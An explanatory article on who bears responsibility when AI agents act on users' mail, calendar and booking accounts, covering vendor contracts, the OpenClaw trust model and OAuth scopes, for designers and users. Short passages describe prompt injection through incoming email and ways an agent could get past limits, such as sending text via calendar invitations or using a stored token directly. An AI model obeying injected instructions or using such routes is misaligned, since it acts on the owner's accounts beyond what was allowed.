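# Who is responsible for safety when AI agents act on users' email and booking accounts

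## The parties and the parts of an agent that handles email and bookings

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, using other programs as well as writing text. An agent with access to a mailbox can search it, answer messages and forward them. If it also has access to a calendar and booking sites, it can move meetings, reserve tables and pay deposits. It does all of this in the account owner's name, so the recipient of a reply sees the owner's address, and the restaurant sees an ordinary customer.

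Several companies and people contribute to each such action. One company trained the language model, the same company or another wrote the software around it, someone connected the accounts, and someone gave the instruction. If the agent books the wrong evening or sends a private message to a stranger, more than one of them could probably have prevented it, and it is often unclear who should have. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that accountability becomes diffuse when different actors are involved in different parts of an agent's life cycle.

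### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers surround it with an agent framework, software that connects the model to tools and accounts and lets it carry out tasks in a loop of steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes this loop. The framework sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools with the inputs each one takes. If the model needs a tool, it returns a tool call, a structured request such as "send this message" or "cancel this booking". The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own", so software runs the operation and passes the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then either makes another call or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

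Ordinary software is always between the model's proposed action and its effect on the world. Somebody wrote that software and somebody runs it, and it can refuse the action, record it or hold it back. An approval prompt holds back a specific action while the agent asks a person to allow or refuse it.

The framework also needs access to the accounts. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service such as Gmail. It usually relies on an access token, a credential that the company running the account issues so that software can act without the password. Each token has a scope, the named set of actions it permits. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT requests a Gmail scope called gmail.modify, which covers reading, composing and sending mail and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. If there is no connector, some agents can use almost any booking site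 through a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It can keep an agent from deleting the files on a laptop, but it gives less protection against a foolish email, because the owner connected the agent so that it could send email.

A well-known weakness of the loop is that the model receives everything as text, so it may follow instructions in a stranger's message as if they came from the user. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email.

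IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that may send any email but must wait for approval each time has a wide action-space and little autonomy. Different people often control the two. For example, an administrator may decide whether an assistant can access the mailbox, while the employee decides how often it must ask for approval.

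### The parties

The model developer trains the language model. The vendor supplies the agent framework or the finished product built on it. The configurer sets up the agent, connects its accounts and chooses its settings; many documents call this party the "operator" or "deployer". The agent acts on behalf of the user, through the user's accounts.

Other parties may never have chosen to deal with an agent. The account host, such as Google or Microsoft, runs the mailbox or calendar and issues the access tokens. A booking site takes the reservation and the money under its own confirmation and refund rules, and it is also an account host if the customer has an account there. Third parties are all those the agent affects who have not agreed to its use, such as the recipient of an email or another customer who wanted the same table.

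One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both model developer and vendor because it trains the Claude models and supplies the Claude assistant. Google is model developer and vendor for Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant, and is also the account host when the customer uses Gmail. The configurer and the user of Gemini Enterprise may be different people. In Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions*, an administrator first configures the Gmail and Calendar actions, and an employee then authorises the connection, edits the assistant's draft and clicks Send. A person with a private subscription to an assistant usually both configures and uses it, often without noticing that they are configuring it.

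*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, is an early statement of this division. It names three primary parties: the model developer, the "system deployer" who builds and operates the larger system, and the user. In one of its examples, a scheduling assistant sends invitations by email. OpenAI is the model developer, OpenAI and the company that built the app share the role of deployer, and the customer is the user.

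The paper dates from the time of GPT-4, which Shavit and colleagues said could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and its categories fit some present arrangements badly. "Deployer" covers both the supplier of a framework and the person who installs and configures it, who may now have no contact with each other. The account host has no role of its own and appears only among the third parties with which an agent interacts. Shavit and colleagues expected responsibility to vary with context and did not intend the scheme as a rule for assigning it. They suggested that more responsibility may fall on the doctor when a diagnostic agent is used in a hospital, but that perhaps more should fall on the company when it markets the same kind of tool to consumers.

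### Hosted and self-hosted agents

How much a vendor can do after delivering the software depends on where the agent runs. A hosted agent, such as Claude with its connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar, runs on the vendor's servers and stays under the vendor's control. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search, draft, send and forward mail, create and delete calendar events, and accept or decline invitations. By default it asks for approval before acting on the user's behalf, except in a setting called Auto mode. The data it retrieves is stored on Anthropic's servers. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organisation's account must enable the connectors before anyone else can use them, which makes that owner a configurer.

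ChatGPT offers a similar arrangement, and this kind of hosted agent can start work without a typed request. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a matching Gmail message arrives and pause if a step requires approval. In these tasks, an email from an outside sender triggers the agent.

A self-hosted agent runs on a machine that the configurer controls, and its code is usually open source. The best-known example is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Late that month Steinberger renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and three days later he renamed it OpenClaw. By early March it had 247,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Version 2.0 came out in August 2026.

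OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a server. When the owner sends a message from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, the Gateway passes it to a language model the owner has chosen and carries out the tool calls the model requests. Suggested uses include summarising inboxes and calendars, sending follow-ups through Gmail and filling in web forms. The agent can also run commands on the machine itself. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a single run can last up to 48 hours by default. The documentation describes each Gateway as a single zone of trust, for people who trust one another.

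The OpenClaw Foundation, an independent non-profit, looks after the project. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, which is one of several donors, but according to OpenClaw, donors do not own or direct it. The Foundation sells nothing and offers no hosted service. Prompts and messages go to the model provider and chat platforms that the owner has configured, and never to the Foundation. By default, the Foundation receives only a daily update check that includes a few technical details about the machine.

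The operator of a hosted agent can change a default for all its customers at once, watch for signs of an attack or switch off a faulty connector. The Foundation can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot stop a mistaken email from leaving somebody's Gateway because it cannot see it. The configurer, who may be a hobbyist with little time, therefore has to monitor the agent and intervene.

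The two kinds overlap somewhat. Most self-hosted agents still send their text to a model on someone else's servers, where the model developer keeps some influence, although OpenClaw can also use a model that runs locally. Companies can also build hosted services on open-source code, and Tencent and Z.ai have both announced services based on OpenClaw. Customers of these services deal with a vendor that stays in control, even though the code is much the same.

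### A dinner invitation

Suppose Dana, a consultant, has connected an agent to her mailbox, her calendar and a booking site that holds her card details. On Monday a client, Omar, emails to invite her to dinner on Thursday with him and two of his colleagues. The agent reads the email and finds that Dana's calendar is free that evening. It replies that she would be glad to come and proposes half past seven. It then books a table for four at a restaurant that takes an 80-euro deposit and keeps it if the party cancels with less than a day's notice.

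That makes at least four tool calls, two of which only read information. The other two change something outside Dana's accounts by giving Omar a promise and the restaurant her money.

Shavit and colleagues describe a comparable case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval for every action, and the user could have chosen not to delegate purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent to the sale. The same analysis of Dana's dinner follows.

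| Step | A possible error | Who could prevent it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Dana connects her accounts | The token permits far more than the job needs | Vendor, by requesting less; account host, by offering narrower scopes; configurer, by refusing excess access |
| The agent reads Omar's email | The model mistakes the date or obeys a prompt injection | Model developer, through training; vendor, by screening incoming text; account host, by filtering hostile mail |
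| It checks the calendar | It misses an appointment in a second calendar | Configurer, by connecting both calendars; user, by keeping them current |
| It replies to Omar | The reply reveals a private matter or goes to the wrong person | Vendor, by building in an approval prompt; configurer, by leaving it on; user, by reading the draft |
| It books the table and pays the deposit | It picks the wrong evening or books twice | Booking site, by asking for confirmation and catching duplicates; configurer, by withholding the card; user, by checking the details |
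| The booking stands until Thursday | Nobody notices the error before the refund deadline | Vendor, by showing a record of actions; booking site, by sending a reminder; user, by reading either |

Dana is both the configurer and the user, so she appears in every row but one. As the user, her job is mostly to notice things, and what she can notice depends on what others show her and when. Omar appears in no row, although a mistaken reply could waste his evening. If Dana's agent is self-hosted, the vendor's entries are limited to what the code already contained when she installed it.

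### Three senses of responsibility

The table covers only the ability to prevent harm. It does not cover whether a party had a duty to prevent it, or liability, meaning who must compensate or face a penalty afterwards. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, builds on a classic taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separates role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. The ability to prevent harm is closest to causal responsibility, but it concerns what a party could do as well as what it did.

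Duty corresponds to role-responsibility, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) defines as the tasks, moral duties or legal duties that attach to a role. According to the paper, an AI system can have tasks but cannot bear duties. Dana can therefore give her agent the task of double-checking dates, but any duty to check them remains with a person or a company. *What's my role?* lists three ways the division of responsibility between people can fail: nobody has the responsibility, two parties have it, or nobody has told the party concerned. For example, if the vendor relies on Dana to read each draft and Dana assumes the software has checked the date, the date goes unchecked.

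Suppose the agent books Wednesday by mistake and the restaurant keeps the 80 euros. The booking site could have caught the error with a confirmation page, but it may have had no duty to provide one. The loss falls first on Dana, whose card paid the deposit, and liability determines whether she can pass it on to anyone.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing the outcome as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. The second view makes it easier to hold a user responsible for a booking that she neither made nor saw. Dana, however, contributed to this booking on almost any account of causation, because she connected the agent and the card.

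There is a practical reason to want the three senses to coincide. Shavit and colleagues argued that accountability should give people an incentive to reduce harm as efficiently as possible, and that at least one person or organisation should answer for every uncompensated direct harm. They also warned that a party might have to answer for an outcome it could not reasonably have prevented. Leaving Dana with the loss encourages more care only if she had a real chance to catch the mistake.

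## What terms, policies and documentation assign to each party

People who connect an agent to a mailbox have usually already accepted a contract with its vendor, and that contract covers many of the questions in Dana's case. The terms of service settle whether the vendor or the customer bears a loss. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the technical documentation describes what the vendor expects of whoever configures the agent. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but a dispute over an 80-euro deposit is unlikely to go to court.

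### A consumer's contract

Besides inputs and outputs, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions", meaning things the service does on the customer's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Replying to Omar and booking the table would both count. The customer is responsible for all Actions, acknowledges that they may contain errors or turn out differently from what she intended, and agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. The terms took effect on 8 October 2025, and the same version was still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

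Dana warrants that she has every permission needed to link outside services and let Claude act in them, and that the Actions she directs will break no law. If a confidentiality agreement covers a client's files in her mailbox, she has to work out whether an AI service may read them. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for losses that arise from third-party services and integrations, and this wording appears to include booking sites.

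Anthropic supplies the service "as is", without warranties, and, as far as the law allows, excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones. If any liability remains, it is capped at the amount the customer paid in the preceding six months or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. A customer who pays 20 dollars a month could therefore recover at most 120 dollars, and one who pays nothing could recover at most 100. Dana's lost deposit would probably fall under either cap, but to recover any of it she would first have to show that the law overrides the exclusion.

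As a customer, Dana agrees to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its losses and reasonable legal fees that arise from her use of the service or its Actions. The terms set no limit on how much she could owe. If the agent forwarded Omar's private message to a competitor and Omar sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask Dana to pay for its defence.

### Business contracts and API keys

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, divide the risk more evenly. Each side limits its liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic defends the customer if a third party alleges that paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property. The customer defends Anthropic against claims about the data it supplied or about use that breaks the usage policy. The liability caps do not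 apply to these indemnities. A misdirected email or a duplicate booking does not normally lead to an intellectual property claim, so Anthropic's indemnity would not normally cover either.

The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate, and must warn its own users to check factual statements. It is also responsible for all activity under its account. The main agreement defines outputs as responses to inputs and has no separate category for actions. If a company runs an email agent on these terms, its explicit duty to evaluate therefore covers what the agent writes, and the general clause on account activity makes the company responsible when the agent sends it.

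These business terms also apply to some private individuals. A self-hosted agent commonly calls its model with an API key, a credential that lets software use the model at the holder's expense. Anthropic's commercial terms govern its API keys, even though they state that the services are not for consumer use. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home with such a key may therefore hold a business contract. Even the intellectual property indemnity in the commercial terms excludes claims that arise from combining the service with technology Anthropic did not provide, such as OpenClaw. In the United Kingdom, however, API keys that individuals use are covered by Anthropic's *Terms of Service* for consumers, a contract with its Irish company.

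### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Two studies of coding tools also record other companies' contract terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) covers OpenAI and Google as of February 2026. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) covers GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, as of August.

OpenAI's users must evaluate output for accuracy and suitability, using human review as appropriate. They may not represent output as human-written when it was not. An agent that answers mail in its owner's name may conflict with this rule, because the recipient will normally assume the owner wrote the message. OpenAI offers enterprise customers an indemnity for some claims about output, but withdraws it if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. It offers no indemnity for beta services.

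Google's general terms, dated May 2024, treat AI functions as part of the wider platform. Customers keep ownership of their content, and the terms include standard disclaimers. The GitHub entries below come from terms for a coding assistant, while Microsoft sells its mail assistant under other documents. They show how one Microsoft company drafts such clauses but do not establish which terms apply in Outlook.

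| Terms and date | Who answers for the result, and who checks it | What the vendor accepts, excludes or recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer, 8 October 2025 | Customer answers for all Actions and must confirm accuracy independently | As is; cap of six months' fees or 100 dollars, whichever is greater; customer indemnifies Anthropic |
| Anthropic, business, 17 June 2025 | Customer answers for its account and evaluates outputs | As is; mutual cap of 12 months' fees; Anthropic indemnifies for intellectual property claims only |
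| OpenAI, Terms of Use, 1 January 2026 | User evaluates output, with human review as appropriate | Warning that output may be inaccurate |
| OpenAI, Service Terms, 9 January 2026 | Enterprise customer must use the safety features to keep its indemnity | Indemnity for some claims about output; none for beta services |
| Google, Terms of Service, 22 May 2024 | User, under general platform terms | Standard service disclaimers |
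| GitHub, individual terms, April 2026 | User must review, test and validate output before use | User's indemnity extends to claims about output built into products |
| GitHub, enterprise AI terms, March 2026 | Customer answers for agents it creates; no express duty to check output | GitHub answers for its commitments in the document |

Loyal Agents, a research project that compared consumer terms in April 2026, describes a similar combination of terms at xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant. By its account, the terms make customers use the service at their sole risk, provide it "as is", cap xAI's liability and restrict high-stakes automation.

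### Usage policies and the ranking of parties

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products and calls them all "users", including configurers and companies that build their own agents on Claude. Users must ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when the agents act through browsers or connected systems. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the changes clarify existing rules, and that new examples show how the rules apply now that Claude does longer and more independent work.

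Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using Claude to send spam or to get around the terms of other platforms. If a restaurant site bans automated bookings, a customer whose agent books there anyway may be breaking both the site's terms and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bans using stored credentials to enter another person's account without authorisation. That would cover an agent that opens a spouse's calendar with a password it finds in the browser.

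Stricter duties apply in areas such as hiring, credit and housing, where a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. They don't cover a dinner reservation, but they do cover a manager whose agent reads job applications and rejects candidates by email. The manager must also tell the candidates that AI was involved.

The disclosure rule fits email less well. It requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders to identify themselves as AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product interface. The rule clearly covers a restaurant's booking chatbot. But Dana's agent emails Omar outside any chat session, and Omar never sees the product's interface, so it is unclear whether Dana owes him the same notice.

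Anthropic can enforce the policy by warning a customer, limiting the service or closing the account, but these measures don't compensate the recipient of a harmful email.

Anthropic also ranks the parties in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and which the company uses in training. It names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions Claude should act on. Operators are the companies or individuals who build on Claude, usually by giving it standing instructions that the end user may not see. Claude should generally trust the three in that order, but the order is not strict. For example, an operator can restrict what users may ask for but cannot direct Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should treat any instructions in the text of an email as information rather than as instructions to follow.

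Anthropic trusts operators more than users because operators carry more responsibility. They must accept the usage policies, which makes them responsible for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Their greater authority therefore comes with greater accountability. This is much less true of Anthropic, which ranks above operators but bears almost none of the loss under its consumer terms. The constitution influences what the model is likely to do with Omar's email, but it is not a contract, so it gives Dana no claim if the model does something else.

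### OpenClaw's licence and trust model

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. The licence provides the code "as is", disclaims all warranties and excludes the authors' liability for damages. It imposes no duty to review the agent's work and does not require the user to indemnify anyone.

Under the *Security trust model* in OpenClaw's documentation, each Gateway serves a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Suppose Dana lets a business partner message her agent on WhatsApp to check when she is free. Unless she has restricted the agent's tools, he can also ask it to search her mail or pay a deposit.

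OpenClaw allows named roles for teammates, but describes them as guardrails for cooperation that do not isolate one person from another. People who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the Gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator. The project uses the same trust model to decide which security reports to accept. It does not normally accept a report of a prompt injection that doesn't also get past another barrier.

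In its general security guidance, OpenClaw calls the software "both a product and an experiment" and says there is "no 'perfectly secure' setup." It advises people setting it up to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. A company may share an agent within one team if the agent handles only business matters, and OpenClaw recommends giving that agent a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts. Signing in to anyone's personal accounts on that machine would remove the separation between business and personal use.

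This advice is more useful to a configurer than a warranty disclaimer because it explains which decisions matter and in what order. The advice is to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. This still demands a lot of hobbyists, who must be able to run separate operating-system accounts and notice that adding a friend to a chat also gives that friend access to the mailbox.

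### Two studies of terms for coding agents

Treude's study, published in May 2026, examined 14 documents governing nine coding assistants and agent tools, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers read them independently and classified the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegation to automated systems. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

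The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for its correctness and legality. They differed more on who pays for lawsuits. Replit, a coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use, while OpenAI protects its enterprise customers against some claims about output. Treude concludes that the contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. That makes more sense for a tool that suggests a line of code to someone who is watching than for one that plans and carries out a series of changes.

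The study compares wording and does not interpret its legal meaning. It also does not examine what happens in practice, where a vendor might refund an angry customer regardless of the contract.

Farrag and Saber compared the contracts with the products. They archived 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use, and recorded for each event who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. A second person reclassified the checking mechanisms without seeing the original labels. Agreement was good (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was measured on only 25 decisions.

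Farrag and Saber's clearest contrast is between GitHub's terms for individual users and its AI terms for enterprise customers. Individual users must review, test and validate output before use. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 expressions of such a duty and found nine in the individual terms and none in the enterprise AI terms. Two related enterprise documents contained one each, but neither use imposed a duty to check. The enterprise AI terms include a clause headed "Shared Responsibility", under which GitHub is responsible for its commitments in the document, while "you are solely responsible for any application or agent you create".

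The heading is consistent with usage in cloud computing, where shared responsibility usually means that the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own configuration, without implying equal shares. Farrag and Saber also caution that a business may have a duty to check even if its contract doesn't mention one, because general law can impose one. Still, GitHub states this duty for an individual developer but not for a large company, which has far more people to do the checking.

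The documentation also described no record showing that a user had performed the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review of a code change, but not whether they approved it or what they considered. The terms of Cursor, another coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating suggestions, but an optional product can approve low-risk changes by itself, using criteria the user set earlier. The record does not distinguish these approvals from a person's.

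Farrag and Saber's claims about missing documentation warrant some caution. Their first version made eight such claims, and other readers refuted five by finding the relevant passage. Farrag and Saber also do not claim that the gap between contracts and records has harmed anyone.

### From code to mail and bookings

Treude's main finding carries over easily to mail agents, because several of the contracts in that sample are not specific to code. Anthropic's consumer terms apply whether Claude edits a program or answers Omar, and the general terms of OpenAI and Google are similarly broad. The clauses of coding companies such as Replit and Cursor are weaker evidence about mail agents.

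The opportunities for checking differ more. A coding agent can propose a change that developers can test and have a colleague review before it takes effect, and they can often reverse a bad change later. An email draft is similar to such a proposal, but nobody else normally reviews Dana's email before it is sent, and she can't undo it once Omar has read it. A booking falls between the two because she can cancel it for free until the deadline.

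A mistake in an email is easier to spot than one in a large code change, which takes skill and time to check. Anyone who remembers the invitation can see that Wednesday is the wrong evening. The difficulty is checking dozens of small actions a day, some of which happen while the user is asleep. The problem of evidence is much the same for email and code. Dana's sent folder shows that the agent replied at 10.14, but not whether she read the draft.

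### Duties without the means to perform them

The main objection to these contracts is that they hold users responsible for things they cannot control. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, Dana is supposed to confirm Actions independently, but she cannot stop a wrong reply that has already gone out. She did not train the model and cannot inspect it. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, she also cannot change how it screens incoming text. Treude argues that users find it harder to validate results as automation increases, although the contracts are written as if they can. Farrag and Saber connect the problem with Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

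Vendors can reasonably reply that only Dana knows she would rather not dine with Omar, keeps a second calendar on paper, and has a client's confidential accounts in one folder, or whether her husband agreed to let the agent into his account. A vendor serving millions of customers cannot find these things out. If it had to pay for every unwanted booking, it would probably restrict the product severely or charge much more for it. The argument is even stronger for OpenClaw, because the configurer chooses the machine, the tools and the people who may send messages, and the Foundation sees none of this.

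But the reply justifies only a duty to give clear instructions, connect only suitable accounts and admit only trusted people. It does not justify making Dana bear the loss when she asked for Thursday, the email said Thursday and the agent booked Wednesday. Nothing she alone knew would have prevented that error. The model developer could have made such errors less frequent, and the vendor could have checked the booking date against the email before paying. Nor does the reply justify making her bear the loss from a prompt injection that the vendor could have screened out, unless she had turned the screening off.

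An approval prompt complicates this division. If the agent showed her "Wednesday, 19.30, deposit 80 euros" and she clicked yes, she had a real opportunity to catch the mistake, and it seems fair for her to bear at least part of the loss. If she had switched the prompts off to save time, her case is weaker than if the product had never offered any. The consumer terms make her responsible for all Actions, regardless of whether prompts were offered, approved or switched off.

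The price of insurance is a better argument for capping liability than for excluding it altogether. Anthropic states that it would not offer its consumer service without the limitations in its terms, and unlimited liability would be hard to sustain on a cheap subscription. Refunding an 80-euro deposit when the agent departs from a clear instruction is a much smaller commitment. But guarding against false claims and working out who caused the error could cost the vendor more than the deposit.

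OpenAI's enterprise indemnity covers customers for certain claims as long as they use the safety features OpenAI supplies. The vendor of an email agent could similarly cover booking errors if the user had left the approval prompts on. Loyal Agents points out that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties towards its own customers even if the model's supplier accepts none.

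## How an agent gets access to a mailbox, calendar or booking account

The vendor's terms make Dana responsible for connecting only suitable accounts. Her choices for her mailbox and calendar depend on OAuth, a standard that lets an account owner give software limited access without sharing a password. Google and Microsoft both use it. Many booking sites don't offer customers anything similar, so an agent has to use the customer's login.

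### The OAuth grant, step by step

Before Dana sees anything, the vendor registers its product with Google and declares which scopes it wants from those Google has defined. Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scopes that will do, partly because users more readily agree to limited, clearly described access.

When Dana clicks to connect Gmail, the vendor's software sends her browser to Google with the names of those scopes. Google asks her to sign in and shows a consent screen describing the access the software is requesting. She can accept or cancel, and some consent screens let her untick individual items. But she can't swap a broad scope for a narrower one that the vendor didn't request. If the product requests gmail.modify and she only wants it to read her mail, she must accept the whole scope or do without the connector.

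If Dana accepts, Google issues a short-lived code, and the vendor's server exchanges it for an access token. The software then attaches the token to each request, and Google checks whether the token's scope covers the operation. Google does not know what Dana told the agent to do. A token that lets the agent reply to Omar also lets it send a copy of her tax return to a stranger, because both count as sending mail.

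An access token typically expires after about an hour, so an agent that works overnight needs a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. On Microsoft's platform, an app requests one through a permission called offline_access. Microsoft explains that this permission lets the app use its existing access while the user is away, but doesn't add to that access. Microsoft's sign-in library requests it by default, so a developer can get lasting access without deciding to ask for it.

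According to Microsoft, an app can request permissions when its developer registers it or later, while it is running. A vendor could start by asking only to read Dana's mail, then ask to send mail when Dana first wants the agent to reply. Asking in stages means more work for the vendor and more interruptions for Dana, which gives the vendor a reason to ask for everything at once.

The grant lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. Dana can usually revoke it in the vendor's settings or in her Google account. Revoking it through Google is safer because it does not rely on the vendor's software to discard the refresh token. Even then, an access token already in use may keep working until it expires.

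### What each scope permits

The tables below list the main scopes for an agent like Dana's. The Microsoft entries are "delegated" permissions, which let an app act for a signed-in user.

| Mail scope | Read | Draft | Send | Change existing mail | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | No | No |
| Google: gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
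| Google: gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google: gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | No |
| Google: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels, trash and drafts | No |
| Google: mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels, trash and drafts | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadBasic | All but body and attachments | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.Read | Yes | No | No | No | No |
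| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Deletion allowed, with no stated limit to the trash |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | No | Yes | No | No |

For calendars, Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference for programmers, lists several narrow scopes, including one that lets an app see only the user's availability. The broadest scope, listed in Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, lets an app share or permanently delete whole calendars.

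| Calendar scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Google: calendar.freebusy | See when the user is free or busy |
| Google: calendar.events.readonly | View events on all the user's calendars |
| Google: calendar.events.owned | View, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns |
| Google: calendar.events | View and edit events on all the user's calendars |
| Google: calendar | All of the above, plus sharing and permanently deleting calendars |
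| Microsoft: Calendars.Read | Read events |
| Microsoft: Calendars.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete events |

### Drafting without sending

Cautious users often want an agent to write drafts but leave the sending to them. Only some account hosts enforce that limit.

Gmail has no permission scope for drafting alone. The gmail.compose scope covers both drafting and sending, and Google also accepts gmail.modify or the full mail.google.com scope for sending a draft. An agent with permission to create a draft in a user's Gmail account can therefore also send it. If the agent's vendor advertises "drafts only", the vendor's software imposes that limit.

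Microsoft separates permission to read and edit mail from permission to send it. Microsoft states that Mail.ReadWrite "Does not include permission to send mail"; sending requires Mail.Send. If an app holds only Mail.ReadWrite, Microsoft will refuse to send a draft, regardless of what the model proposes or how badly the vendor wrote the software.

This protection comes with a broad permission, because an app that only needs to create drafts can also read and delete everything else in the mailbox. In *Mail.Write permission granularity* (2021), the developer poiuytrez asked Microsoft for a write-only permission, calling the existing one far too broad for creating a message. Mail.ReadWrite also lets an app rewrite the subject, body or recipients of a message that has already arrived. Microsoft will start blocking this on 31 December 2026, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying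 Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Apps will then need a separate permission, which only an organisation's administrator can grant. Until then, an agent with Mail.ReadWrite could alter the date in Omar's invitation, and Dana would have trouble proving what he originally wrote.

Calendar access can also let an agent get around a ban on sending email. When an assistant creates an event with guests, the calendar service commonly emails them an invitation. Google Cloud says the assistant in Gemini Enterprise creates the event and emails the attendees once the employee clicks Send. An agent with no permission to send mail but full control of events may therefore still be able to reach Omar, with whatever text it puts in the event description.

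A limit in the vendor's software still gives some protection. If the framework gives the model no tool for sending email, the model cannot send email through the framework. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model not to send. The limit fails if the software has a bug or someone steals the token. It may also fail if a self-hosted agent can run commands on its own machine, because the agent may be able to find the stored token and contact Gmail directly.

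### The smallest set for the dinner

To handle Omar's invitation in Gmail, the agent needs to read a message, check whether Dana is free and send a reply. The scopes gmail.readonly, calendar.freebusy and gmail.send are enough. If Dana also wants the dinner in her calendar, calendar.events.owned would cover both adding it and checking for conflicts, at least for the calendars she owns.

Microsoft's equivalents are Mail.Read, Mail.Send and permission to read the calendar. The calendar permission may reveal more about her appointments than Google's free/busy scope does. Nylas, which supplies mail and calendar connectors to other developers, says it needs Calendars.Read even for a free/busy query.

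Even the minimum includes gmail.readonly, which covers every message in the account, when the agent needs only one. Those messages may go back twenty years. Scopes limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform, but none restricts it to mail from Omar or to replies about Thursday. Google offers add-on scopes that let software read messages only while the add-on is running, and send only when the user interacts with it. These would work if Dana opened the invitation herself and asked for help, but not for an agent that answers mail while she is asleep.

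Actual connectors often request more access than the dinner requires. ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, which also lets it draft and relabel mail and move it to the trash. A general assistant may well need these permissions for other tasks. Instinct, an assistant made by Spear Street Technology, gets broader access. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), linking a Google Workspace account gives the company access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks, though the dinner requires only two of these services.

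Workplace connectors differ in how much access they request. *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, from the account-management software company Okta, lists Google's broadest calendar scope as required to create a single event, although the narrower calendar.events scope would allow it. The same connector can create a reminder with calendar.events. Cronofy, which makes scheduling software, has a free/busy mode that requests only basic identity details, the list of calendars and the times when the user is busy.

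People who set up an agent can find it hard to limit the permissions it requests, even when they try. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation tool n8n needed Gmail only for sending, but Google detected requests for reading, modifying, composing and full access. The user had not configured these requests and attributed them to n8n. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, a developer named Dishant could not send email through Nylas's connector without the Mail.ReadWrite permission, although Microsoft itself requires only Mail.Send. Dishant suspected that the connector created a draft before sending it, and asked what organisations with strict permission policies were supposed to do.

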